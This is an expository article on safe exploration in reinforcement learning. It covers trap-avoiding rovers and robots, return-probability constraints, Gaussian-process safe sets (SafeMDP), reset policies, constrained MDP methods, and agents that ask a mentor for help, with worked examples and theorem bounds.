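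However, the Bayesian agent's survival depends on its prior. If it gave paradise a 60 per cent chance at the first step, it would value the lethal try at 0.6 and take it. AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments, can also stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their theorem. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) points out that Bayesian agents can fail to become optimal even when they consider only finitely many deterministic environments and give each a positive probability. The paper's optimistic agents do become optimal in this setting, but they have to test favourable possibilities that a cautious agent would not try.

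In an online forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen called the theorem "nothing too surprising". His advice on safe exploration was "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He suggested having a person or some other trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf. One reader compared the agent to a toddler, who is protected while exploring enough to become a capable adult. The paper ends with a similar comparison to parents, who try to make a child's surroundings nearly free of traps, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. The child should learn from this which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate later.

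Later work studies how much outside help such an agent needs. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that pure trial and error is hopeless because any untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster". They prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing fraction of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. Under further assumptions about how learnable the mentor's policy is, they give an algorithm whose risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that tends to zero as the number of steps grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves a no-regret guarantee for an agent that can ask for help in Markov decision processes with irreversible transitions.

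## Rovers and robots that explore only where they can return

An agent without a mentor can still explore safely if it knows enough to recognise a way back before it sets out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lists such prior knowledge as one of three assumptions behind existing guarantees. The others are that the agent can recover from every error and that it can get outside help. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of skiers who stay out of a valley because they know it has no lift. They turn this rule into a mathematical constraint that lets an agent follow a plan only if it could probably get home from wherever the plan has taken it.

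### The chance of getting home

Suppose the rover leaves its home state s₀ under an outbound policy. At some unpredictable step T its operators recall it, perhaps because its battery is low, and it switches to a return policy. Moldovan and Abbeel call the outbound policy δ-safe if at least one return policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{the rover reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\delta$$

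Here s_T is the rover's state when it is recalled. The average is over possible outbound trips and terrains, weighted by the rover's current beliefs. Every policy satisfies the constraint in a communicating environment, so it matters only where there are traps. Setting δ to 1 would usually rule out every plan, because almost any journey has some small chance of disaster.

Safety depends on the rover's whole plan, so a list of safe places, though simpler, is not enough. Suppose each pass along a narrow ledge carries a 5 per cent chance of sliding into a pit. A rover that goes out and back once has a 90 per cent chance of getting home, while one that makes twenty passes has only a 36 per cent chance. At δ = 0.8, only the first plan is safe, even though both use the same ledge.

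A rover also has to be able to identify a safe route home, not just be certain that one exists. If two tunnels lead home and one contains a pit, a rover that can't tell them apart has an even chance of choosing the wrong one.

Planning with average probabilities also fails. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5, and the rover can climb at most one level per move. After one tempting move, the rover's way back depends on the height of a square it has not yet seen. All five heights are equally likely and one of them would block its return, so the true chance of return is 80 per cent. A rover that plans with averages treats each attempt to climb back as a fresh 80 per cent chance, so it calculates that it is certain to return eventually. But the square's height doesn't change, so if the first attempt fails, all later attempts fail too.

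Checking the proper condition exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. In effect, the rover in the proof must pass through a series of gates to get home. Each gate has three doors, which hidden switches open and close, and the same switch may control doors in several gates. Deciding whether the rover has any chance of getting home means deciding whether some setting of the switches leaves at least one door open in every gate. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

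Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They do plan with the average transition probabilities, but subtract a penalty wherever the rover is unsure of them:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'|s,a)-\bar p(s'|s,a)\big)\big]$$

P is the unknown true probability and p̄ is its average under the rover's beliefs. In the example with five heights, σ is −0.32, so the estimated chance of return, v, satisfies v = −0.32 + 0.8 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method puts the chance of failure at 0.4, twice its true value. The method may reject a safe plan, but if the rover's beliefs are sound, it never accepts one whose chance of return is below δ.

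The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state. It then finds the outbound policy that is expected to reveal the most about the terrain while keeping the overall chance of return above δ. The rover takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated this on real elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map. After 15,000 steps the reduction was 7,680 at δ = 0.98, 12,660 at δ = 0.90 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. A rover with no safety constraint achieved only 3,214, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the constraint to average probabilities, without the penalty, did as badly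 even at δ = 0.98. These seem to be single runs, but the team also found in many random grid worlds that a safety constraint increased the area explored.

However, the safety level applies to each plan separately, and the algorithm makes a new plan after every step, with the rover's current square as the new home. If the rover takes the full 2 per cent risk allowed on ten separate occasions, its chance of avoiding every trap is about 82 per cent. A long-lived rover would therefore need a limit on its total risk.

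### SafeMDP: declaring ground safe before driving on it

Moldovan and Abbeel's method has to solve a large optimisation problem at every step. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, reduced the computation by considering separately whether a place is safe and whether the rover can get there and back. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the rover knows where each move will take it but does not know each square's safety score r(s), such as the firmness of the ground. This score must stay at or above a threshold h, and the rover gets a noisy measurement of it when it visits a square.

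A Gaussian process lets the rover predict the score elsewhere. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, in this case over possible maps of firmness. A function called the kernel specifies how closely the scores of two squares tend to agree, usually according to the distance between them. A measurement at one square therefore also narrows the prediction for its neighbours. For every square the process supplies a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which give a confidence interval:

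$$\mu_{t-1}(s)\;\pm\;\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\sigma_{t-1}(s)$$

The number β sets how cautious the rover is. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

1. It updates the interval for each square, keeping only values that also lie within all earlier intervals for that square. Call the lower end l(s).
2. It marks a square s as safe if some square s′ that the rover may already visit satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here d is the distance between the squares and L is the most that the score can change per unit of distance.
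3. Of the marked squares, it admits those that the rover can reach in one move from ground it may already visit, and from which it can return to that ground through marked squares.
4. It looks for admitted squares where a good measurement could show that new ground is safe, and picks the one with the widest interval.
5. The rover drives there by the shortest safe path and takes a measurement.

The algorithm stops when the widest interval in step 4 is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

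In a small example, firmness runs from 0 to 10, with h = 5 and L = 1 per square. Squares A, B, C and D form a row from west to east, and the rover may already visit A and B. Square F is south of B, at the foot of a drop that the rover can't climb. The only exit from F leads east to G, which has a ramp up to C. The rover measures B and finds a lower bound of 6.5 on its firmness. It then drives to C, whose firmness is still the most uncertain of the squares it may visit, and finds a lower bound of 7.

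| Square | After measuring B | After measuring C |
|---|---|---|
| C | At least 5.5, and the rover can return to B: admitted | Measured |
| D | At least 4.5: not marked | At least 6: admitted |
| F | At least 5.5, but no safe way back: not admitted | Safe way back through G and C: admitted |
| G | At least 4.5: not marked | At least 6: admitted |

F was firm enough from the start, but the rover could not enter it until a measurement at C showed that the way out was firm too. If the lower bound at C had been only 5.5, G would have stayed unmarked and the rover still could not have entered F.

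### What SafeMDP guarantees, and what the Mars test shows

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the rover never visits a square below the threshold. (η is the chance of failure that the designer will accept.) They also prove that after a finite number of measurements it has admitted every square that any algorithm could safely admit with accuracy ε. The proof needs the following assumptions:

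- The rover's moves have known, certain outcomes.
- The safety score is smooth, with known limits on how rough it is relative to the kernel and how fast it changes with distance.
- Measurement noise is bounded and averages zero.
- The rover starts in a set of safe squares among which it can move freely.

The theorem also needs a very wide safety margin:

$$\beta_t = 2B+300\,\gamma_t\,\ln^3(t/\eta)$$

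B is the limit on roughness, and γ_t is the most information that t measurements could provide about the map. With 525 measurements and η = 0.05, √β is at least 488 if γ_t is at least 1. The rover would then have to estimate the height difference between two level squares to within about a millimetre before crossing.

In their test, Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2, which gives a margin of 1.4 standard deviations under the formula for the interval. If the Gaussian process describes the terrain correctly, the true value falls below this lower bound about 8 per cent of the time. The test therefore used a looser version of the algorithm that the theorem doesn't cover.

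The test used elevation data for a 120 m by 70 m area of Mars, divided into squares 1 m wide. The simulated rover could climb 30 degrees, but the team set the threshold at 25 degrees as an extra precaution. The area had a hill the rover could not climb in one corner and a crater it could not leave in another. Each version ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

| Exploration rule | Result |
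|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area, with no unsafe move |
| Safety threshold, but no check for a way back | Soon got stuck without a safe path onward |
| Check for a way back, but no safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| SafeMDP without the search for measurements that open new ground | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |
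| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The comparison is good evidence that the rover needs both the threshold and a way to return. It is weaker evidence that a rover could explore unfamiliar ground safely and productively, because the team had to tune the Gaussian process to achieve both. On a real mission, engineers would have to choose those settings before they knew the terrain.

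The rule also keeps the rover out of places that are harmless but inescapable, such as a rich plain at the foot of a slope it can descend but not climb. Taken literally, the rule would forbid every journey, because battery wear is also irreversible. Designers therefore have to decide which parts of the state must be recoverable, and SafeMDP in effect requires this only of position.

### Robots that undo their own work

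A robot arm learning to push a puck has no map showing a way back, so *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) has the robot learn how to return. The method trains a forward policy, which attempts the task, together with a reset policy, which tries to restore the starting conditions so that the robot can practise again.

The reset policy also works as a safety check. Before the robot carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, the algorithm estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this estimate is roughly the probability of getting back. When the estimate is below a threshold, the robot abandons the attempt and starts resetting, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort. Because estimates for unfamiliar situations are unreliable, they train several networks, usually 20, to make the estimate,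 and in most experiments the robot aborts if any network's estimate is below the threshold. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the robot calls for a person to perform a "hard" reset.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning. In a simulated pushing task, the robot earned the same reward as an ordinary learner with half as many hard resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and earned more reward, since it wasted less time stranded at the bottom. The grid-world figure is a median over ten runs. Each setting for the two simulated robots was run five times, and their medians include only the runs that solved the task.

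This method needs much less prior knowledge than SafeMDP, but it doesn't protect the robot from its first accident. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a hard reset. They also treat all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Another weakness is that the running robot counted as reset if it was standing upright near its starting point, so a robot that knocked over a lamp and walked back would count as having left no trace.

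*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well such methods work when resets are rare. Its benchmark, EARL, consists of six simulated tasks in which the robot is reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, compared with every 100 to 1,000 in ordinary experiments. EARL measures how well the final policy performs the task from its usual starting position and how much reward the robot collects while learning.

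The table shows the first score, averaged over five runs, for the three tasks scored from 0 to 1. Forward-backward learning alternates between doing and undoing the task, as in *Leave no Trace*. R3L has the robot seek out unfamiliar states between attempts, and VaPRL gives it a graded series of starting points.

| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
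| Forward-backward learning | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary learner, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The methods for rare resets work well on the first two tasks and fail almost completely on the third. Sharma and colleagues suggest that resets keep a learner close to the start and the goal, while a robot left alone drifts into parts of the world where it learns little. In the peg task, the peg got stuck around the box that held the goal.

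Training with rare resets can also help a policy cope with new starting positions. When the team started the mug task from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4 per cent of its performance, compared with 14.3 per cent for forward-backward learning and 2 per cent for VaPRL. Recovering from many awkward positions seems to prepare a robot for new ones.

The two scores can also rank the learners differently. The ordinary learner collected the most reward during training on two of the six tasks, because it could stay at the goal once it got there. A robot that has closed a door earns reward for as long as the door stays closed, so it has no reason to open it and practise closing it again. EARL measures reward, so a high score does not show that the robot avoided damage.

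### Starting from a policy that already works

More recent methods search for safe policies instead of safe places. They use constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d. For example, each collision might add 1 to a robot's cost.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) assumes that designers can supply at least one policy that meets the budget, perhaps from a simulator. The algorithm learns a model of how the robot moves and estimates the model's uncertainty. For a fixed number of episodes, it runs whichever safe policy is predicted to visit the situations where the model is most uncertain. It counts a policy as safe only if it stays within budget under every model that fits the data. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies count as safe. After these episodes, the algorithm maximises reward among the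 safe policies.

The proof makes smoothness assumptions similar to those for SafeMDP, but allows continuous states and random disturbances. In ten episodes on each of two simulated balancing tasks, ActSafe never behaved unsafely, while a version that ignored the model's uncertainty did. On tasks where the robot sees only camera images, ActSafe broke the constraints much less often than earlier methods, though it sometimes earned slightly less reward. For these tasks, however, the robot first collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. The team compares this to supervised practice, and a rover would need to do it somewhere that mistakes would do no harm.

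ActSafe may collect very little reward while it explores. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SOOPER, which keeps a cautious policy in reserve throughout, in the same role as the rover's way home. At every step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the reserve policy. If the total reaches the budget, the reserve policy takes over. With a budget of 5, for example, a robot that has already incurred a cost of 2 may not take an action after which the reserve policy might incur another 3.5.

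Between episodes, SOOPER trains the agent in its learned model. Each simulated run ends when the reserve policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would earn from then on. The agent therefore learns to avoid the takeover whenever it can safely earn more. Wendl and colleagues prove that the robot meets its budget in every episode with high probability, and bound the total reward it loses while learning.

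Both guarantees are weaker than they sound for an agent with one life. A budget on expected cost permits a small chance of disaster in each episode. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, a 1 per cent chance of crashing is within the budget, and over 100 such episodes the chance of at least one crash is 63 per cent. SOOPER also discounts costs. With γ = 0.99, a robot certain to incur a single cost of 1 at step 300 has an expected discounted cost of only 0.05. Both methods learn in episodes, and someone or something returns the robot to a starting state after each one.

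Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on physical hardware, and report that the results support their theory. Earlier hardware work mostly concerned simpler controllers. The methods that As and colleagues describe safely tuned real systems with little data, but could adjust only a few settings at a time. Turchetta and colleagues mention that researchers tuned a quadrotor's controller this way. Sharma and colleagues note that other teams have had physical robots practise unattended. Their own benchmark and the experiments in *Leave no Trace* ran entirely in simulation.

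How much a hardware trial shows about safety depends on how many chances the robot had to fail. If it completes 100 episodes without falling, its chance of falling could still be about 3 per cent per episode, since a robot with that chance would do this about one time in twenty. To show with similar confidence that the chance is below one in a million per step, it would have to run for about three million steps without a fall, which takes about five weeks at one step per second. The numbers of falls, human interventions and steps would therefore be more informative than a statement that the robot met its constraint.

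### When proof of safety expires

All these guarantees assume that what was safe when the agent measured it remains safe, which is often untrue in continual learning.

SafeMDP can never remove a square from its safe set, because it keeps only values that agree with all earlier intervals. Suppose the rover has found that the firmness of B lies between 6.5 and 7.5, and then the ground thaws. New measurements put the firmness between 3.5 and 4.5. No value lies in both intervals, so the algorithm's estimate for B becomes meaningless. The theoretical versions of ActSafe and SOOPER combine old and new evidence in the same way. The practical version of ActSafe uses only the latest model, and Turchetta and colleagues used only the latest interval in their Mars test, so in those versions the safe set can shrink.

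Even then it may lapse too slowly. An ordinary Gaussian process gives a reading from last year as much weight as one from today. If the rover has nine readings of 7 for square B and the true firmness falls to 4, the average is still 6.7 after one new reading and takes 19 to drop below the threshold of 5. Meanwhile the interval keeps narrowing, because the process treats every reading as further evidence about the same fixed quantity.

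One remedy is to give older measurements less weight. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites one such method, *Safe time-varying optimization based on Gaussian processes with spatio-temporal kernel*. A spatio-temporal kernel treats two readings as closely related only if they are close in both place and time. As a reading ages, the interval widens again, and the square eventually loses its approval unless the rover returns to measure it. But safe optimisation usually allows the learner to try any setting at any moment, so a rover would still need the check for a way back.

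The designer also has to say how fast the world can change. Suppose the safety score of any square can fall by at most v per day. A measurement taken at square s′ on day t₀ then shows that square s is safe on day t only if

$$l_{t_0}(s')-L\,d(s,s')-v\,(t-t_0)\;\ge\;h$$

With v = 0.1, the lower bound of 6.5 at B keeps B open for 15 days and its neighbour C for only 5. The return path must still be safe when the rover reaches it, so if the return takes three days, the trip needs an extra margin of 0.3. The rate of change also limits how many squares the rover can keep open. If each measurement takes a day, including the drive, the rover can maintain about 15 squares like B at v = 0.1, but only three at v = 0.5.

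A limit on the rate of change covers thawing ground or gradual wear, but not a rockfall or a seized wheel. To allow for sudden changes, the designer would have to make v so large that every measurement expired almost at once.

A hardware fault, unlike a change in the terrain, leaves the rover's height measurements correct. If a wheel seizes and the rover can climb only 10 degrees instead of 25, it can recalculate the safe set as soon as it knows the new limit. But it may be at the foot of a 20-degree slope that it had counted on climbing, with no safe way back and no safe set to start from. Its designers could have prevented this by requiring from the beginning that every return path stay below 10 degrees, but that would have closed much of the terrain to the rover while all six wheels worked.

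## Agents that ask a mentor before acting in unfamiliar situations

An agent can learn about a danger without encountering it, and without a map that shows a way back, by asking a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted policy. For example, a rover could ask its operators before driving down a slope that it might not be able to climb back up. The operators cannot answer a question at every step, so the agent has to choose when to ask. Plaut and colleagues study how rarely an agent can ask and still be almost as safe as its mentor.

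### Multiplying the chances of survival

In their model, the agent receives an input x_t at each step, a list of n numbers that describes the situation, such as the slope and firmness of the ground ahead. It then either chooses an action y_t or asks the mentor and does what the mentor's policy π^m prescribes. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product of its payoffs. Its regret is the amount by which this falls short of the mentor's chance on the same inputs:

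$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

The dangers at different steps need not be independent, because each payoff is conditional on survival up to that point. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. A rover that crosses a slope safely knows that it survived, but not whether its chance of surviving was 99.9 per cent or 60 per cent.

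The usual goal in learning theory, regret that grows more slowly than time, is too weak when mistakes can be fatal. Suppose an agent makes √T mistakes in T steps, and each mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal. Over a million steps it makes 1,000 mistakes, and its chance of survival is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Over a hundred million steps it makes 10,000 mistakes, and its chance of survival falls to about 0.005 per cent. By the usual standard the longer run is still an improvement, because the average danger per step is one in ten million rather than one in a million.

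Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, which means that the total regret tends to zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. This is possible even though danger can only accumulate during a run, because the agent knows T from the start and can take smaller risks from the first step when T is larger.

### Borrowing answers from similar situations

To act without asking, the agent needs some reason to trust an answer it received earlier. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation: for some number L, any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

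$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The first term is the agent's chance of surviving at x if it does what the mentor would do at x, and the second is its chance of surviving at x if it does what the mentor would do at x′. If L is 0.001 per degree of slope, a rover on a 14-degree slope adds at most 0.2 percentage points to its risk by copying the mentor's answer for a 12-degree slope.

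Local generalisation alone is not enough, because Plaut and colleagues' impossibility result for agents that rarely ask holds even under this assumption. In their construction, the input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. They divide the range into equal sections. Within each section, one action is perfectly safe, while the other becomes more dangerous towards the middle, as steeply as L allows. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so knowing the right action in one section does not help the agent identify it in the next.

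The construction uses more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps. Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, with 10,000 sections. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and there it can only guess. Each wrong guess adds a risk of one in 40,000 on average, and the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 0.001 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the mentor.

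This mentor is hard to learn from because the right action can switch at any of thousands of places. The positive results require a mentor with a simpler policy. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension of a class of policies, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. Rules of the form "drive on slopes below c degrees, otherwise go round" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule allows driving on a steep slope but not on a gentler one. In the construction, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

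### How the agent decides when to ask

The designer gives the agent a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. If the class is infinite, the algorithm uses a finite set of representatives. All candidates start with the same weight, and at each step the agent proceeds as follows:

1. With a fixed probability p, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
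2. Otherwise it draws a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and considers the action that this candidate proposes.
3. Among its stored answers, it looks for the most similar input at which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If there is none within a certain distance, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
5. If there is one, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, sets the weights, which keep the number of mistakes low. The comparison with stored answers limits the harm from each mistake.

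Suppose slope is the rover's only input and the distance limit is 0.5 degrees. The rover has stored "drive" at 12 degrees and "go round" at 20. It reaches a slope of 12.3 degrees, and the candidate it draws proposes driving. The stored "drive" is 0.3 degrees away, so the rover drives. With L at 0.001, this adds at most 0.03 percentage points to its risk. At the next slope, of 17 degrees, the candidate again proposes driving, but the nearest "drive" is 5 degrees away, so the rover asks the mentor. It would also ask before driving up a slope of 19.8 degrees, because the stored answer 0.2 degrees away is "go round".

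Plaut and colleagues set the distance limit at T^(−2/(2n+1)). Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/(2n+1)), but the cost of each one shrinks twice as fast in the exponent. The expected regret and the expected number of questions, Q, then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]=O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[Q]=O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^n\Big)\right)$$

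where D is the greatest distance between any two inputs. The theorem covers two cases. In the first, d is the VC dimension of the candidate class, and no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely. In the second, an adversary may pick the inputs freely and σ plays no part, but d is the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure. It is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner, when the learner sees the right answer after each step.

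The table leaves out the constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the bounds scale.

| Numbers in the input, n | Steps, T | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1 billion | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 million | 6% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 billion | 2% | 13% |
| 10 | 1 million | 52% | 72% |
| 10 | 1 billion | 37% | 61% |

If it takes ten numbers to describe the danger, the agent would need about 10⁸⁴ steps before it asked the mentor on only 1 per cent of them. The guarantee is therefore useful only when a few numbers are enough.

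### Actions with lasting effects

Regret based on the product of payoffs does not count the mistake of entering a bad situation, because it compares the agent and the mentor only on the inputs that the agent meets. Suppose a rover drives into a valley from which even the mentor would escape only half the time. If the rover also escapes half the time, its regret in the valley is zero, although the mentor would never have gone there. Plaut and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether an agent could earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions while consulting the mentor less and less often.

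*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) shows that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor for help, even when some mistakes are irreversible. It defines regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each acts separately from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches a rich plain and the agent falls into a crater on the first day, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses afterwards. The environment may have infinitely many states, and the agent is never reset.

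The proof has three steps. The first takes any algorithm that learns from seeing the right answer every time, and has it learn only from a random sample of steps. The second adds the comparison with stored answers, as before. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and uses the fact that the agent never sees its payoffs. Its behaviour cannot depend on them, so the guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The team can therefore choose payoffs that reflect how likely the agent's action is to lead where the mentor's would have led. This makes the total chance of straying from the mentor's course about T^(−1/(2n+2)). A run that strays loses at most T points, so the regret is at most about

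$$T\cdot T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}=T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

and the number of questions grows at the same rate. For n = 1 and a million steps, this comes to a loss of about 0.03 points per step and questions on about 3 per cent of steps, again without constants.

Here regret that grows more slowly than T does protect the agent. Suppose the mentor earns the maximum of one point per step and a wrecked agent earns nothing. If the agent had a fixed 1 per cent chance of being wrecked in the first half of its run, it would lose at least 0.5 per cent of T on average. The theorem rules out a loss proportional to T for long runs. An agent wrecked in the last few steps loses little reward, but the guarantee against catastrophe still covers that case.

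The condition on σ is harder to meet when actions have lasting effects, because it now applies to where each action leads. If a rover's wheels take it almost exactly where it steers, its next position is so concentrated that σ is close to zero and the bound is useless. The designer then needs a candidate class with a finite Littlestone dimension. Even the class of simple cutoff-slope rules has an infinite Littlestone dimension if slopes can take any value, since an adversary can keep presenting slopes between the steepest one marked "drive" and the gentlest one marked "go round". Rounding the slopes makes the dimension finite. If the rover records them to a tenth of a degree up to 45 degrees, it can halve the set of possible cutoffs with each mistake, so it makes at most eight mistakes.

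The algorithm also needs to know T, but a continual learner has no planned end. The usual remedy, which the paper mentions, is to run the algorithm in stages, each twice as long as the one before. This seems to weaken the guarantee, because the short early stages take larger risks and later stages cannot undo a catastrophe. For n = 1, the risks of all the stages add up to about six times the risk of the first stage, even over an endless run. A designer could make this total small by making the first stage long, but it would not tend to zero as the run went on.

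### Agents that weigh possible worlds

In earlier mentor algorithms, the agent starts with a prior over possible worlds and asks the mentor when it is still uncertain about something important. These algorithms have no measure of similarity.

Cohen and colleagues proved that guaranteed optimality leads to destruction or incapacity, and they propose an agent called Mentee as an alternative. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. It explores only by letting a mentor act for a while, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more about the world or the mentor's policy. Mentee has a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor in any computable environment if its planning horizon stays bounded.

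However, as with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from whatever state Mentee has reached, so a rover that is already wrecked still satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't limit what Mentee does between handovers to the mentor, when a mistaken belief could lead it to choose a lethal action.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent ranks possible worlds by how probable it considers them and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those worlds. To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent samples one possible world and one possible mentor policy from its beliefs. It asks the mentor when the sampled policy's value in that world exceeds the agent's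 own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as driving over the rim of a crater. For the true world, imagine a twin that behaves identically until the rover first drives over the rim and gives no reward from then on. Until that happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the truth, so the ratio between their probabilities stays fixed. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the worlds that the agent considers. Driving over the rim then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. (The impossibility proof for optimal agents works the other way round, with a twin in which driving over the rim leads to paradise.)

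The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the twin's prior probability divided by w. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. It only has to be simple enough for the agent's possible worlds to include one that detects it.

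The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic, though. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.99999, and β = 0.95 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent assigns the true world a much higher probability when it starts acting. If this raised w to 0.5, β = 0.9995 would be enough.

The theorem applies equally to harmless events, so a rover that has never photographed a sunset may leave the first photograph to its mentor. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor once drives across a thin crust without harm, the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent won't do the same.

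Despite its caution, this agent can outperform its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Plaut and colleagues' algorithms learn only what the mentor would do, so they cannot deliberately improve on the mentor's choices.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* gives a stronger guarantee, because its agent approaches the best possible reward. The mentor, which Kosoy calls the advisor, only has to avoid every trap and, in every state, take some optimal action with a probability above a fixed ε. For example, an advisor that avoids every trap but takes an optimal action only one time in ten in each state would qualify for ε = 0.05.

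The agent considers N hypotheses, each of which pairs a possible environment with a possible advisor policy. It draws one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a set number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor could take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose. The advisor's choice helps the agent distinguish between the hypotheses, so it eventually stops needing help.

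As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the bound on the loss per step shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the bound on the number of handovers grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a planning horizon of a hundred million steps, these factors are 0.01 and 100. But the constant in the loss bound grows at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. For a thousand hypotheses, N^(3/2) is about 32,000, so the loss bound would guarantee nothing at that horizon.

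All three Bayesian agents need a prior that includes the true world, and their beliefs are very hard to compute over a realistic range of worlds. Cohen and Hutter give no finite bounds and describe their agent as tractable only for very simple model classes. The similarity-based algorithms need a reliable way to measure distance instead of a prior over worlds.

### Testing the mentor and the measure of similarity

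The guarantees are only as good as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per step has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million steps, yet an agent that matched it exactly would have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

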